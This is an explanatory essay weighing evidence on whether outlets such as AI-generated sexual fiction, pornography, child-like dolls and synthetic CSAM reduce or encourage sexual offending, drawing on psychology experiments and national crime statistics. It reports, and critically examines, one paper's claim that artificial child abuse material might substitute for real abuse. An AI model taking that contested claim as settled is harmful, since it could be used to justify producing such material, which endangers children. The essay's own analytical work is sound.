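# Do AI outlets for harmful desires prevent real harm or encourage it?

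## What does it mean for an outlet to replace harm or to reinforce it?

Some people ask AI systems for stories, role-play or images depicting acts that would be grave crimes. A man might, for instance, ask a chatbot to write a story about a violent rape or to play a character in the scene. If the characters are invented and the output is only text, the exchange itself has no victim, but people disagree about how it affects what he does afterwards. Some think it makes him less likely to attack anyone because it satisfies some of the desire, while others think it makes him more likely to because it strengthens the desire. The answer matters to legislators, who decide which material to ban, and to AI companies, which decide what their systems will produce. The dispute is much older than AI, and most of the evidence on it concerns pornography, violent films and sex dolls.

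An *outlet* is content or an object through which someone acts on a harmful desire without directly harming a person in that act. *Substitution* means that using the outlet makes the user less likely to commit the real offence. *Reinforcement* means that using it makes the user more likely to commit the offence, by strengthening the desire or weakening restraint. A third possibility, which people tend to leave out of public debate, is that the outlet has no effect on offending.

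*Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) describes three possibilities for dolls that resemble children. A doll might protect children by giving its owner another sexual outlet. It might raise the risk by strengthening his attraction and his belief that acting on it is acceptable. Or it might serve purposes unrelated to offending, such as companionship. When the paper was written, nobody had tested whether such dolls lower or raise risk, although several authors had already drawn legal conclusions from the hypothesis that they raise it. The paper also left open the possibility that the relation between dolls and risk could differ between owners.

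*Escalation* is movement over time to more extreme material, or from material to offences against people. An *entry effect* occurs when the outlet draws in people who would otherwise not have developed the interest or acted on it. Escalation describes a sequence without specifying its cause, so the order of events needs checking before anyone blames the material. Babchishin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant*, checked this order in Canadian police files on men who had offended with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of real abuse. They compared the first two sexual offences of 85 men. Ten (12%) went from CSAM to a contact offence, meaning a sexual offence committed in person against a victim. Thirty-five (41%) went the other way, so the CSAM offence on file cannot explain their earlier contact offence. The remaining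 40 committed a second CSAM offence. The ten who escalated were about 4% of all 255 men in the files whose first sexual offence involved CSAM.

### Adding up the harm

The case for AI-generated material as an outlet usually rests on two claims, that material involving no real child may harm nobody in the making and that access to it could prevent real offences. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) find both claims in philosophical work that predates current image generators, and they reject both. One of their objections to the first is that people use these tools to alter pictures of real children. They dispute the second because they expect some users to escalate. They also expect "inhibition erosion", meaning that people who are attracted to children but have so far avoided abuse material may take up the synthetic kind because it seems safe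 or legal.

So at least three questions are in play. What does the outlet do to people already inclined to offend? Whom does it draw in, and what happens to them? Does producing the material harm anyone? An answer to one settles nothing about the others. A man who credits fiction with keeping him out of trouble is evidence about people like himself. He is no evidence about a teenager who came across the same fiction by accident. A simple sum keeps the questions apart:

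**Net harm per year = (already inclined users × change in their yearly chance of offending) + (new users × change in theirs) + harm from production**

Substitution makes the first term negative and reinforcement makes it positive. The entry effect sets the size of the second.

This calculation adapts a formula from drug policy, in which total harm equals harmfulness per use, times intensity of use per user, times the number of users. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco from the US National Academies, takes the formula from Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter. The chapter's main warning is that these factors move together. When a product looks safer, more people may start, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may go back. Small risks can also add up. In the chapter's example, each light drinker has only a small to moderate chance of causing an accident or injury, but light drinkers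 as a group account for almost half of the damage from alcohol because there are so many of them.

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves.

| Group | People | Yearly chance of offending without the outlet | With the outlet | Change in offences per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inclined users | 10,000 | 2% | 1.5% | 50 fewer |
| New users | 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 60 more |

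The result is ten more offences a year, not counting any harm from production. Yet the outlet's defenders and critics can both be right about different people. In the table, the risk of offending falls by a quarter for each inclined user and quadruples, from a very low base, for each new user.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the inclined users' chance fell to 1.3% instead of 1.5%, the outlet would prevent 70 offences, ten more than it would cause. With the original rates, it causes more offences than it prevents once it has more than about 83,000 new users. Nobody knows the real rates or numbers of users that precisely. The calculation also treats all offences as equally grave and covers only one year, although some of this year's new users may become inclined users next year. Harm from production isn't measured in offences, so including it requires a judgement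 about how to weigh one kind of harm against another.

Tobacco research has a real example of the same arithmetic. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* simulates the US population in 2014. E-cigarettes led 2,070 additional adult smokers to quit for good, with an uncertainty range from 42,900 fewer quitters to 46,200 more. They also led 168,000 additional young people towards daily smoking. The net result was about 1.5 million years of life lost. Other modellers find a net benefit. Lee, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reduction in US mortality*, cite estimates that largely replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes would prevent between 1.6 and 6.6 million US deaths by 2100. The results are not directly comparable, because the simulation takes a small amount of switching and a large amount of starting from survey data, while the other estimates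 assume that most smokers switch. Arguments about outlets for harmful desires can go wrong in the same way if each side counts only the people an outlet diverts from harm or only those it draws towards it.

### Attraction and offending

People who are "already inclined" may have a desire without acting on it. In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) stress that many people with such attractions never commit a sexual offence. They also cite estimates that attraction to children is the main or only motive for roughly 25–50% of people in prison for child sexual abuse. The rest had other motives, so attraction is neither sufficient nor necessary for the offence.

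Lievesley and colleagues use a model from the psychologist Michael Seto in which an offence requires both a motive, such as attraction or a high sex drive, and something that makes it easier to act on that motive, such as antisocial traits, drinking or access to a victim. The model is compatible with both hypotheses and can't show which is right. Fictional sexual material (text, drawings, computer graphics or role-play that depict invented people) could heighten arousal and encourage permissive beliefs, or it could provide release and reduce the motive to seek out a child.

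New users are just as mixed. Some have a long-standing attraction to children but have never acted on it. Others may have no such attraction. *Crossing the Line*, a study of escalating pornography use, describes evidence that some people use CSAM mainly because it is extreme, rather than because they have a specific sexual interest in children.

All this affects whom researchers can study. Samples drawn from police files and prisons consist of people who offended, so they leave out anyone whom an outlet kept from offending. Samples from online support forums are skewed the other way, because they consist of people who want to stay out of trouble and are willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

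### What different studies can show

A *confound* is something else that changes along with access, or differs between users and non-users, and could explain the result. A country that legalises pornography may also be growing older, richer or better policed in the same years. A *selection effect* is a difference between users and non-users that existed before they chose to use or avoid the outlet. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Natural Experiments*. Evaluations of a British cycle-training scheme compared children at schools that took part with children at schools that did not, and found that the trained children cycled much more. A later study compared children who happened to answer a survey before their training with children who answered it afterwards, and the difference disappeared. The earlier result probably reflected differences between the schools that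 offered the training and those that did not.

Crime figures can also mislead because of a *reporting effect*, a change in how many offences reach the police without a change in how many people commit. This effect can be large for sexual offences. In 2024, police in the United States heard of 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), which draws on a national survey of victims. The figure for 2023 was 46%, according to MCASA's fact sheet *Why Survivors Don't Report* (2025). Some of that drop is probably noise in the survey, but taken at face value, it would nearly halve the police count with no change in the number of assaults. Public attitudes can also affect reporting. In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2020) compared sexual crimes with other crimes across 30 countries and estimated that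 the #MeToo movement raised reporting of sexual crimes by 10% within six months.

A randomised trial would deal with confounds and selection by letting chance decide who gets the outlet, so that the groups differ only by luck. There are almost no such trials of these outlets. Researchers cannot lawfully hand out illegal material, and an ethics committee would not accept a trial whose bad outcome is the rape of an adult or the abuse of a child. Offending is also rare and hidden. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the invented fall from 2% to 1.5% would need nearly 11,000 people in each group for a year, or about 22,000 in each for the new users. Real rates can be lower still. Babchishin and colleagues cite a study of 4,658 men with CSAM offences in which 0.3% of those with no other kind of sexual offence committed a new contact offence within five years, compared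 with 6% of those who had committed both kinds.

Smaller trials would have to measure something other than offences. Lievesley and colleagues found no study of fictional material as a treatment tool. They suggest adding it to an existing programme for people with offence-related sexual thoughts and tracking outcomes such as sexual preoccupation. That would be informative, but a fall in preoccupation would not establish a fall in abuse.

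Researchers therefore rely on *natural experiments*, in which something unrelated to crime changes people's access. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) calls these the approach of choice when a trial is impossible or unethical. A good one rules out rival explanations one at a time. In 1995, Sri Lanka banned imports of the pesticides most often used in suicides, and suicide by self-poisoning fell by half. Craig and colleagues (2017) note that suicide by other methods barely rose, that the fall was specific to Sri Lanka, and that neither changes in how deaths were recorded nor wider economic trends could explain it. A study of outlets needs to rule out rival explanations in the same way.

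An *instrumental variable* is something that shifts people's use of the outlet but has no other link to offending, so it can stand in for random assignment. *Causal inference with observational data* gives an example from medicine, where some doctors prefer to prescribe one stop-smoking drug and some another. If smokers end up with one doctor or the other more or less by luck, comparing the doctors' patients comes close to a randomized trial of the drugs. For online material, the instrument might be the date on which fast broadband reached a town. But broadband also changes how people meet, work and spend their evenings, so it may affect offending in other ways. The method also measures the effect only on people whose use changed because of the instrument, so it reveals little about those who would have obtained the material anyway.

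Two published scales rank study designs by how well they deal with these problems. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Security ratings for Secondary Data Analysis (SDA) studies* (2025) was written for research on crime and violence, and What Works Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* was written for local economic policy. Both give their top mark only to randomised trials and put simple comparisons near the bottom. The Youth Endowment Fund rates comparisons of trends between places level with the best natural experiments, while What Works Growth rates them a step lower. The list below applies What Works Growth's stricter order to outlets, starting with the strongest design.

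| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial that counts offences | The effect on the people in the trial | The entry effect, since researchers choose the participants |
| Natural experiment with near-random access | The net effect of access on a population | Which users gained and which got worse |
| Trend in a place that gained access, against a similar place that did not | The net effect, if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel | Other events, or reporting effects, in only one of them |
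| Users against non-users, with statistical adjustment | Whether users offend more than non-users who look similar on paper | Differences that nobody measured |
| Users against non-users, or before against after, with no adjustment | That use and offending go together, or do not | Nearly every confound |
| Accounts from people who offended, with no comparison group | The order of events, and possible mechanisms | Whether the outlet changed anything |

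Laboratory experiments are hard to place in this order. Random assignment lets them provide strong evidence about causes, but they measure attitudes, arousal or mild aggression and cannot measure crimes.

Even a well-run natural experiment can miss effects that offset each other, because it measures only the sum of the first two terms. In the invented example, the two groups together would commit 220 offences a year without the outlet and 230 with it, a rise of less than 5%. That is under half the size of the reporting effect that Levy and Mattsson found, and the percentage would be smaller still in statistics that included everyone else's offences. A researcher would most likely report no effect, even though the outlet had prevented 50 offences and caused 60 others.

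## Does acting on a desire in fantasy weaken it or strengthen it?

An outlet might make offending less or more likely in at least eight ways, and several could operate in the same person at once. They differ in the evidence a researcher should expect to see.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Catharsis | Desire builds up like pressure, and expressing it lets the pressure out | The closer the outlet comes to the real act, the greater the relief |
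| Short-term satiation | Orgasm lowers arousal for a while | Risk falls at once, whatever the material, and the effect soon wears off |
| Time taken up | A person busy with the outlet is not near a victim | Any equally absorbing pastime works as well |
| Sexual satisfaction | The user is less frustrated and stops fighting his own thoughts | Preoccupation falls over weeks and returns if he gives the outlet up |
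| Conditioning | Repeated pairing with pleasure makes a cue arousing | Arousal to that cue grows with each pairing, even in someone it first left cold |
| Habituation | Familiar, milder material loses its effect | The response fades, then recovers when the material changes |
| Rehearsal of a script | The user practises a sequence of actions in his mind | Later behaviour follows the details of the fantasy |
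| Loss of inhibition | Beliefs such as "no one is harmed" weaken restraint | Beliefs change before behaviour does, without any change in arousal |

Acting on a desire in fantasy could replace acting on it in real life if it provides catharsis, satisfies the user, leaves them sated, or takes up time they would otherwise spend pursuing the desire. It could also make real acts more likely by strengthening the desire through conditioning, serving as rehearsal, or lowering inhibitions. Habituation could have either effect, since a bored user may lose interest or look for something more extreme.

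### Venting anger

Most people who speak of an outlet probably have catharsis in mind. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) traces the idea to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who thought that bottled-up emotion caused psychological symptoms and that expressing it brought relief. On this "hydraulic" view, letting anger out in small amounts prevents an explosion later. Early experiments contradicted this view. In a 1959 experiment, the researcher's accomplice insulted the participants, and half of them then hammered nails for ten minutes. Those who had hammered were afterwards more hostile to the accomplice than those who hadn't.

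Bushman's own experiment was much larger, with 600 American college students. Each wrote a short essay and got it back with terrible marks, supposedly from another student. Two hundred then hit a punching bag while looking at a photograph of the supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another 200 hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the last 200 sat quietly for two minutes. All rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise and choose its volume and length.

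The students who punched while thinking about the critic were angrier than those who sat quietly, by 0.31 standard deviations, and more aggressive, by 0.30. These differences are modest. If you picked one student at random from each group, the puncher would be angrier about 59% of the time. Students who punched while thinking about fitness fell in between and did not differ reliably from those who sat quietly.

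Bushman concluded that doing nothing works better than venting, but the experiment had no group that sat quietly and thought about the critic. Dwelling on the insult could therefore explain the whole effect, with the punching adding nothing. That would still be a problem for defenders of outlets, because a fantasy also keeps its target in mind.

Later evidence suggests that venting is useless on average rather than harmful. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as meditation and yoga lowered anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal lowered them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The figure was 0.03 for aggressive activities and 0.13 for punching or kicking an object, though the latter came from only seven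 estimates and was not statistically significant. Results varied a lot between activities, with jogging raising anger and ball sports reducing it.

### From anger to sexual desire

Sexual arousal has an end point that anger lacks. Orgasm reduces desire for a time, and men usually cannot become aroused again straight after ejaculating, as Akins (2004) notes in *The Role of Pavlovian Conditioning in Sexual Behavior*. Hitting a punching bag has no comparable effect on anger. Substitutes also seem to work differently. Bushman cites a 1977 review which found that venting anger can calm the body only when people direct it at the person who provoked them, whereas sexual arousal can plainly lead to orgasm with a stand-in. Anger about an essay may also fade by itself, but a sexual interest keeps coming back, so doing nothing may be enough to end the anger but not the sexual interest.

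The anger experiments apply more directly when the desire itself involves anger. A man who writes stories about hurting a particular ex-partner is doing something close to what Bushman's students did with the photograph.

The difference between satiation and catharsis matters for policy. If the calming effect comes from orgasm, ordinary adult pornography should calm a man who is attracted to children as well as fiction about children would, unless adult pornography doesn't arouse him. The argument for making fiction about children available therefore depends on catharsis, or on some lasting satisfaction that only such fiction provides.

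The evidence on satisfaction is mostly self-reported, and it conflicts. Lievesley and colleagues cite research linking suppressing an attraction to children with a higher self-rated risk of offending, but people who feel close to offending may also try harder to suppress the attraction. In another study they cite, some people used masturbation with fantasy to cope and to avoid abuse images. In a third, some abstained from masturbation because they thought abstaining kept them safe.

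### Can people learn to be aroused by something?

In 1965 the British researchers McGuire, Carlisle and Young proposed that unusual sexual interests grow through masturbation. In their account, an accidental early experience supplies a fantasy, repeated pleasure strengthens it, and other interests fade. If they were right, each use of an outlet would strengthen the desire.

In *Sexual Fetishism*, Rachman (1966) tried to create a sexual interest in boots in the laboratory. He showed three men a slide of women's boots immediately before slides of nude women. The men took 24, 30 and 65 trials to respond sexually to the boots five times in a row. The response died away during extinction, which normally means showing the cue without the reward, but it later reappeared. Rachman and Hodgson (1968) repeated the experiment with five men in *Experimentally-Induced "Sexual Fetishism"* and added a control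 condition in which the nude slides came before the boots. None of the men responded to the boots five times in a row in that condition, which suggests that the original pairing had taught them a real association.

These samples are tiny, and men can partly control the erections being measured. Akins describes a 1969 experiment in which men cut their erections by half during erotic films when the researchers asked them to, and all of them could produce an erection without a film. A participant who guessed the purpose of the boots could have produced the expected result. By 2004, Akins knew of only one properly controlled experiment on men. It had nine participants, and only the three who saw a picture of a jar of pennies just before erotic images became increasingly aroused by the jar. An experiment on women paired an amber light with an erotic video 50 times and found no difference from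 the control group.

Later work has not produced a clear effect either. *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* reports no genital conditioning in men. In women, some self-reported arousal returned when the setting changed after extinction, so learned associations may survive when they seem to have gone. In a review, psychologist Heather Hoffmann accepts that people can learn sexual arousal but calls the experimental demonstrations "neither numerous nor robust".

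Results in animals are stronger. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* describes an experiment in which male quail could copulate with a stuffed female before meeting a live one. Over successive trials, the researchers gradually covered the stuffed bird in towelling until no quail features remained. These males tried to mate with the cloth-covered object more often than males for whom it had been fully covered from the start. This resembles escalation in small steps, but the males also got access to a live female each time.

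None of the human experiments created a lasting sexual interest. There is also little good evidence that therapists succeeded in redirecting men's arousal through masturbation, which counts against strong conditioning. In *The Motivation-Facilitation Model of Sexual Offending*, Seto (2017) finds no support for learning as the explanation of paedophilia and points instead to signs of atypical brain development, some dating from before birth. An outlet is therefore unlikely to implant an attraction to children in someone who has none. It might still strengthen an existing attraction, and the experiments could understate that effect. The response to the boots faded once the reward stopped, whereas someone who masturbates to an outlet supplies the reward every time, perhaps for years.

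Experiments on habituation have similar problems. O'Donohue and Plaud (1994), in *The conditioning of human sexual arousal*, reviewed studies of habituation, sensitisation (in which repetition strengthens a response) and conditioning, and concluded that flaws in the studies weakened the case for all three. Even a reliable result would not settle the main question. If men respond less to a film by its tenth showing and recover with a new one, that is a reason to expect them to want novelty, but they might find it in another film of the same kind.

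### Scripts and beliefs

Rehearsal and loss of inhibition could raise risk without strengthening the desire. Lievesley and colleagues cite studies in which people's sexual fantasies matched their behaviour reasonably well. The match was generally closer in people with a high sex drive, but weaker for sexual interest in children. A match is poor evidence of rehearsal, though, because people also fantasise about things they have already done. *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls* (Harper, Lievesley and Wanless, 2022) cites a 2009 study in which fantasy and pornography use were associated with deviant sexual behaviour only among people who scored high on psychopathy.

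The belief that "no one is harmed" may be true of an invented story, but it becomes dangerous if the user extends it to real people. *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors*, a meta-analysis of people attracted to children who have or have not acted on it, cites evidence that among people who have offended against children, believing that sex with adults is good for children is associated with reoffending. Enjoying a story is very different from believing that, and some offenders may adopt the belief afterwards as an excuse. To show that the outlet was to blame, a study would have to find that the belief came after the fiction and before the offence.

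### Where an outlet enters Seto's model

In Seto's motivation-facilitation model, an offence requires a motive, then facilitators that overcome the person's restraint, and finally an opportunity. The motive can be a paraphilia (an intense and unusual sexual interest, for instance in children or in non-consent), a high sex drive, or a strong urge to find new partners. Facilitators can be lasting traits, such as impulsiveness or hostility towards women, or passing states, such as drunkenness, low mood or high sexual arousal. An opportunity means access to a victim with nobody nearby who would step in.

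The model fits the evidence that men who commit CSAM offences are often attracted to children, but tend to be less antisocial and have less access to children than men who commit contact offences. Seto himself warns that the evidence is largely correlational.

An outlet could enter with either sign at every stage:

- **Motive:** Orgasm may lower sex drive for a while, and conditioning may strengthen a paraphilia. Someone who wants new partners may get little from an outlet that involves no partner.
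- **Facilitators:** Arousal can weaken restraint before orgasm, and permissive beliefs can weaken it for longer. Relief from a low mood ought to help, but Seto reports an experiment on 48 non-offending men in which good moods and bad moods both made cues of violence or non-consent less off-putting.
- **Opportunity:** An evening alone with a screen is an evening away from potential victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, on the other hand, count AI-generated CSAM as a situational risk because it is easy to obtain and to customise. That argument is strongest for the offence of using such material, since easy access to images does not by itself give anyone access to a child.

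The model also implies that the same outlet will affect some people more than others. An outlet can do little to reduce the risk from a man with a strong attraction and firm self-control, because he was already unlikely to offend. It could raise or lower the risk far more for an impulsive man who is often alone with children. Harper and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether any effect of owning a doll depends on traits such as psychopathy.

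### Hours and years

Over hours, satiation and the time spent using an outlet should lower risk, perhaps after a brief rise while the user is aroused. Over years, satisfaction should keep it lower, whereas conditioning, rehearsal and permissive beliefs should slowly raise it. Risk can fall in the short term and still rise in the long term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an outlet halves a man's risk of offending for a day, and that he uses it every other day. His average risk falls by a quarter. If each year of use also raises his underlying risk by 10%, then after three years that underlying risk is about a third higher, which cancels the benefit. If he continues, his risk will be higher than if he had never started.

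If he stops after those three years, he loses the daily relief and keeps the stronger desire, so his risk jumps by a third. He could truthfully say that the outlet calms him and that he is worse without it, but so could a man whom the outlet had only helped. To tell the two men apart, a researcher would need to know each man's risk before he started using the outlet and follow it for years.

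## Did sex crime fall in countries that legalised pornography?

Following individual users for years is hard, but several countries changed their rules on pornography nationwide and kept police statistics before and after. The best-known studies cover Denmark, Japan and the Czech Republic. Recorded rape did not jump and stay high in any of the three when pornography became common, and recorded sexual offences against children fell. Milton Diamond, a sex researcher at the University of Hawaii, took this as evidence that pornography substitutes for sex crime. The records are compatible with his explanation and with several others.

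### Denmark

Denmark lifted its ban on written pornography in 1967. Pictures became legal on 1 July 1969, according to The Local's *Denmark legalized pornography 50 years ago* (2019), but sales began before legalisation. *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime* (Esses, 1985) dates the free sale of non-violent erotica in Copenhagen to 1965 and the arrival of violent pornography to about 1967–68. Reports of sexual offences were fairly stable from 1948 to 1966, then fell sharply until 1970. Time's *Pornography* reported a 25% drop for 1967, and a 1969 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported a further 9% drop for Copenhagen in 1968.

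The Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky made this fall famous, although he attributed much of it to a drop in reporting. Kutchinsky (1992) recalls in *The Politics of Pornography Research* that his main hypothesis was that people had come to see some offences as less serious and so reported them less often. He found that this explained every decline except those in peeping and physical sexual offences against children. Changes in the law could not explain the pattern, because he had counted only offences whose legal definition stayed the same. Rape did not fall. Police recorded 5.5 rapes per 100,000 people in 1964 and 5.7 in 1974.

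The Danish case for substitution therefore rests on two kinds of offence. The timing supports it, since the fall came after 18 stable years and within a year or two of the material's arrival. But much else about Danish sexual life was changing in the late 1960s. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Exposure to violence and other forms of crime* (2024) dates the country's first national victim surveys to the early 1970s, so no survey can confirm that fewer children were victims.

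Recorded rape later rose, however, starting after 1978 in Denmark and after 1975 in Sweden, which had legalised pornography in 1970. By 1984 the rate was about 50–60% above its 1964 level in both countries, and by 1989 the Swedish rate was 115% above its 1964 level. Kutchinsky suspected that the increase was due to better reporting. The whole Swedish increase since 1975 was in completed rapes indoors, a category that includes rape by partners and dates, which victims had often not reported.

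West Germany, which legalised pornography in 1973, provides the best evidence of a real fall. Between 1971 and 1989, recorded rapes by strangers fell by 38% and group rapes by 57%, and victims are more likely to report these than other rapes. However, the overall rape rate began to fall only after 1983, ten years after legalisation. Kutchinsky concluded that pornography had not led to a substantial increase in rape, which is a weaker claim than that it had prevented any.

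The psychologist John Court argued that rape had risen wherever pornography laws were relaxed. His table gave Copenhagen 16.32 rapes per 100,000 people in 1974, but Kutchinsky points out that the police figure was 8.51, almost the same as in 1964. Court's claims about Britain were also poorly supported. The Williams Committee, an official inquiry that reported in 1979 and whose text appears in Backlash's *Analysis of crime statistics*, noted that sexual offences in England and Wales had been rising since the 1940s and that nobody had measured how much pornography was on sale. The committee also refused to draw any conclusion from evidence pointing the other way, because it covered too short a period. Recorded rapes in London rose from 75 in the first half of 1977 to 122 in the first half of 1978, when police raids cut the supply of magazines.

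### Japan

Diamond and Uchiyama (1999), in *Pornography, Rape, and Sex Crimes in Japan*, compared recorded crime from 1972 to 1995. Japan kept its obscenity law throughout, but police and judges applied it more loosely, gradually at first and then markedly in 1990 and 1991. Diamond (1999), in *Real-life World Effects of Pornography*, gives a rough measure of supply: the number of items that local authorities listed as harmful to minors rose from about 20,000 in 1970 to 76,000 in 1996.

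Recorded rapes in Japan fell by 68%, from 4,677 to 1,500, and the number of juvenile rape offenders fell from 1,803 to 264. Cases of public indecency fell by a third. But murders also fell, by 38%, and violent crime by 60%. Diamond and Uchiyama included these offences as a control, and their decline suggests that Japan was becoming less violent for reasons unconnected with pornography.

The timing also weakens the case, because about 98% of the fall in recorded rapes came before the main loosening of the rules. The number was already down to 1,548 by 1990. Over the next five years it hardly changed, while sexual assaults rose by a third, from 2,730 to 3,644. Pornography had been spreading since the 1970s, so Diamond could still link it to the fall. But that argument rests on two long trends running in opposite directions, and many other things in Japan also changed steadily between 1972 and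 1995. Diamond names some of them, including sex education and closer supervision of children, and accepts that such changes may explain much of the fall.

Only 5–10% of rape victims in Japan go to the police, who record half or less of the cases they hear about, according to Johnson in *Is rape a crime in Japan*. On those figures, police statistics include at most one rape in twenty. Diamond argues that reporting probably became easier over the period. Police set up specialist rape units in 1983, and more open talk about sex may have helped victims to speak. If so, the true fall was larger than the recorded one.

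Diamond's own figures make that less certain, because the share of recorded rapes committed by strangers rose from 61.6% in 1979 to 79.5% in 1995. If the 1979 share also held in 1980, recorded rapes by strangers fell by about a quarter between 1980 and 1995, while those by people the victim knew fell by about 70%. The larger fall was in the kind of rape that victims are least likely to report, the reverse of the West German pattern. Diamond reads it as a real decline in rape by acquaintances and relatives, but it could equally mean that fewer of those victims were going to the police, or that the police were recording fewer of their complaints. Gang rapes also became rarer, which is harder to explain by changes in reporting.

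Comparing places within Japan is a stronger design than comparing years. Japanese prefectures restricted young people's access to sexual and violent material in two waves, around 1960 and around 1980. The second wave was mainly a response to motorcycle gangs rather than sex crime. Researchers who compared the prefectures estimated that the restrictions raised forcible indecency, such as forced kissing and touching, by 16% in the long run and had no effect on rape. This gives some support to the idea that such material substitutes for lesser sex offences. But prefectures that introduced restrictions because of gangs may also have policed young people more closely, and so recorded more of their offences.

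### The Czech Republic

The Czech case seems to offer the clearest before-and-after comparison of the three. The communist government banned all pornography, even pictures of naked bodies, from 1948 until it collapsed in November 1989. Within a year, pornography was sold openly. Possessing "child pornography", the term that the law and the studies use for CSAM, was not a crime until October 2007.

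Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2010), in *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, compared the 15 to 17 years before the change with the 18 years after it, using offences reported to the police. They found the following:

- **Child sexual abuse:** Reports dropped at once after 1989, rose again to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell. The average for the later period was significantly lower.
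- **Rape:** Reports rose briefly and then returned to their level under communism, between about 500 and 750 a year.
- **Indecent exposure, peeping and similar offences:** Reports fell significantly, though the records start only in 1986, which leaves a short baseline.
- **Other crime:** Robbery, assault and non-sexual murder rose significantly, while the small number of sexual murders did not.

The paper concludes that pornography gives potential offenders a substitute, so that these men masturbate instead of offending, and that legal access to CSAM works in the same way. It does not approve of using real children to make CSAM, but suggests that artificially produced material might serve as a substitute.

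"Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic" reports the fall in child abuse as a test of statistical significance (t = 6.7) rather than as a percentage. The test compares the average of the earlier years with the average of the later ones, but the paper acknowledges that abuse reports had been declining since the early 1970s, for unknown reasons. Any steady decline will pass such a test. A series that falls by the same amount every year for 34 years gives a t of 9.8 when split in half. The significant result is therefore no evidence that anything changed in 1989. The immediate drop is better evidence, but it lasted only a few years before reports climbed again, while pornography was still legal and magazine sales were rising. One publisher's sales passed 4 million copies in 1995, a year in which abuse reports peaked. The paper also has an erratum, dated October 2011, so anyone reusing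 its statistics should check them against it.

Diamond and colleagues attribute the peaks of the late 1990s to a government campaign against child prostitution, some of the earlier reports to false accusations by divorcing parents, and the brief rise in rape to the disorder of the revolution. These explanations may all be right, but if campaigns, divorce and disorder can raise the numbers, their absence or opposite can lower them. Diamond and colleagues don't apply the same scrutiny to the falls.

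### What the rise in other crimes rules out

The most persuasive evidence in the Czech study is that sexual offences fell after 1989 while robbery and murder rose. The rise in those crimes makes it unlikely that society had become safer overall or that the police had stopped recording crimes. A shrinking male population doesn't explain the fall either, since the number of men aged 15 to 64 grew.

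Robbery rose for its own reasons, so the rise in other crimes doesn't show that sexual offences would also have risen if pornography had stayed illegal. Dušek (2005), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Democracy*, studied eight Czech regions from 1980 to 2000. Police and prosecutors charged 78 people for every 100 robberies in 1988, but only 36 in 1992. New limits on detention and new rights for suspects made cases harder to bring, while open borders and richer households gave thieves more to steal. Dušek estimates that weaker deterrence explains 54% of the growth in robbery between 1989 and 2000, 61% of that in theft and 68% of that in intentional injury.

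He found no significant effect of deterrence on rape, even though the number of people charged per 100 recorded rapes fell from 69 to 48. If rape responds little to the risk of punishment, it would have risen less than robbery after 1989 whether or not pornography was legalised. The contrast between rape and other crimes is also less striking in his figures than in the Czech study. Recorded rape rose 18%, from an average of 6.0 per 100,000 people in the 1980s to 7.1 from 1990 to 2000. Intentional injury, which is more comparable to rape than robbery is, rose 26%.

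| Country and years | Recorded sexual offences | Other recorded crime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1964–84 | Rape up about 50–60% | Non-sexual violence up 165% | Kutchinsky |
| Sweden, 1964–89 | Rape up 115% | Non-sexual violence up 261% | Kutchinsky |
| Japan, 1972–95 | Rape down 68%, sexual assault up 16% | Violent crime down 60% | *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* |
| Czech Republic, 1980s against 1990–2000 | Rape up 18% | Injury up 26%, robbery up 339% | Dušek |

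Dušek did not study child sexual abuse, and for that crime the rise in other crimes is even weaker evidence that the recorded drop was real. A rise in theft doesn't show whether children tell teachers about abuse, or whether teachers call the police. A police state also watches families closely, so it might have found cases that no victim reported. After it collapsed, such cases could have gone unrecorded while the abuse continued. Diamond and colleagues reply that Czech society became more sensitive to sexual crime after 1989, with new support groups and better police training, which should have increased reporting. That is plausible for the later years but less so for the first months, when the drop occurred. The country held its first victim survey in 1992, too late to settle the question.

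In 2000 the law began to treat other forms of forced sex as severely as forced intercourse. This should have raised the count of rapes, which makes it more striking that the count stayed stable. However, the study tracks the number of men but not the number of children, and fewer children would mean fewer potential victims.

### From countries to people

Even without these problems, a fall in abuse after legalisation would not show that the people who used pornography became less dangerous. Inferring what happens to individuals from figures for a whole group is called the *ecological fallacy*.

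A fall in the national total can hide a rise in offending among pornography users. In a made-up example, a country has a million men, who commit 1,000 sexual offences a year. It then legalises pornography, and 300,000 of them start to use it. Their yearly rate of offending rises by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, so they now commit 450 offences instead of 300. Over the same period, better child protection halves the rate among the other 700,000, who now commit 350 instead of 700. The national total falls from 1,000 to 800. A researcher with only the totals would report that offences fell by a fifth after legalisation, and would miss the 150 extra offences linked to pornography.

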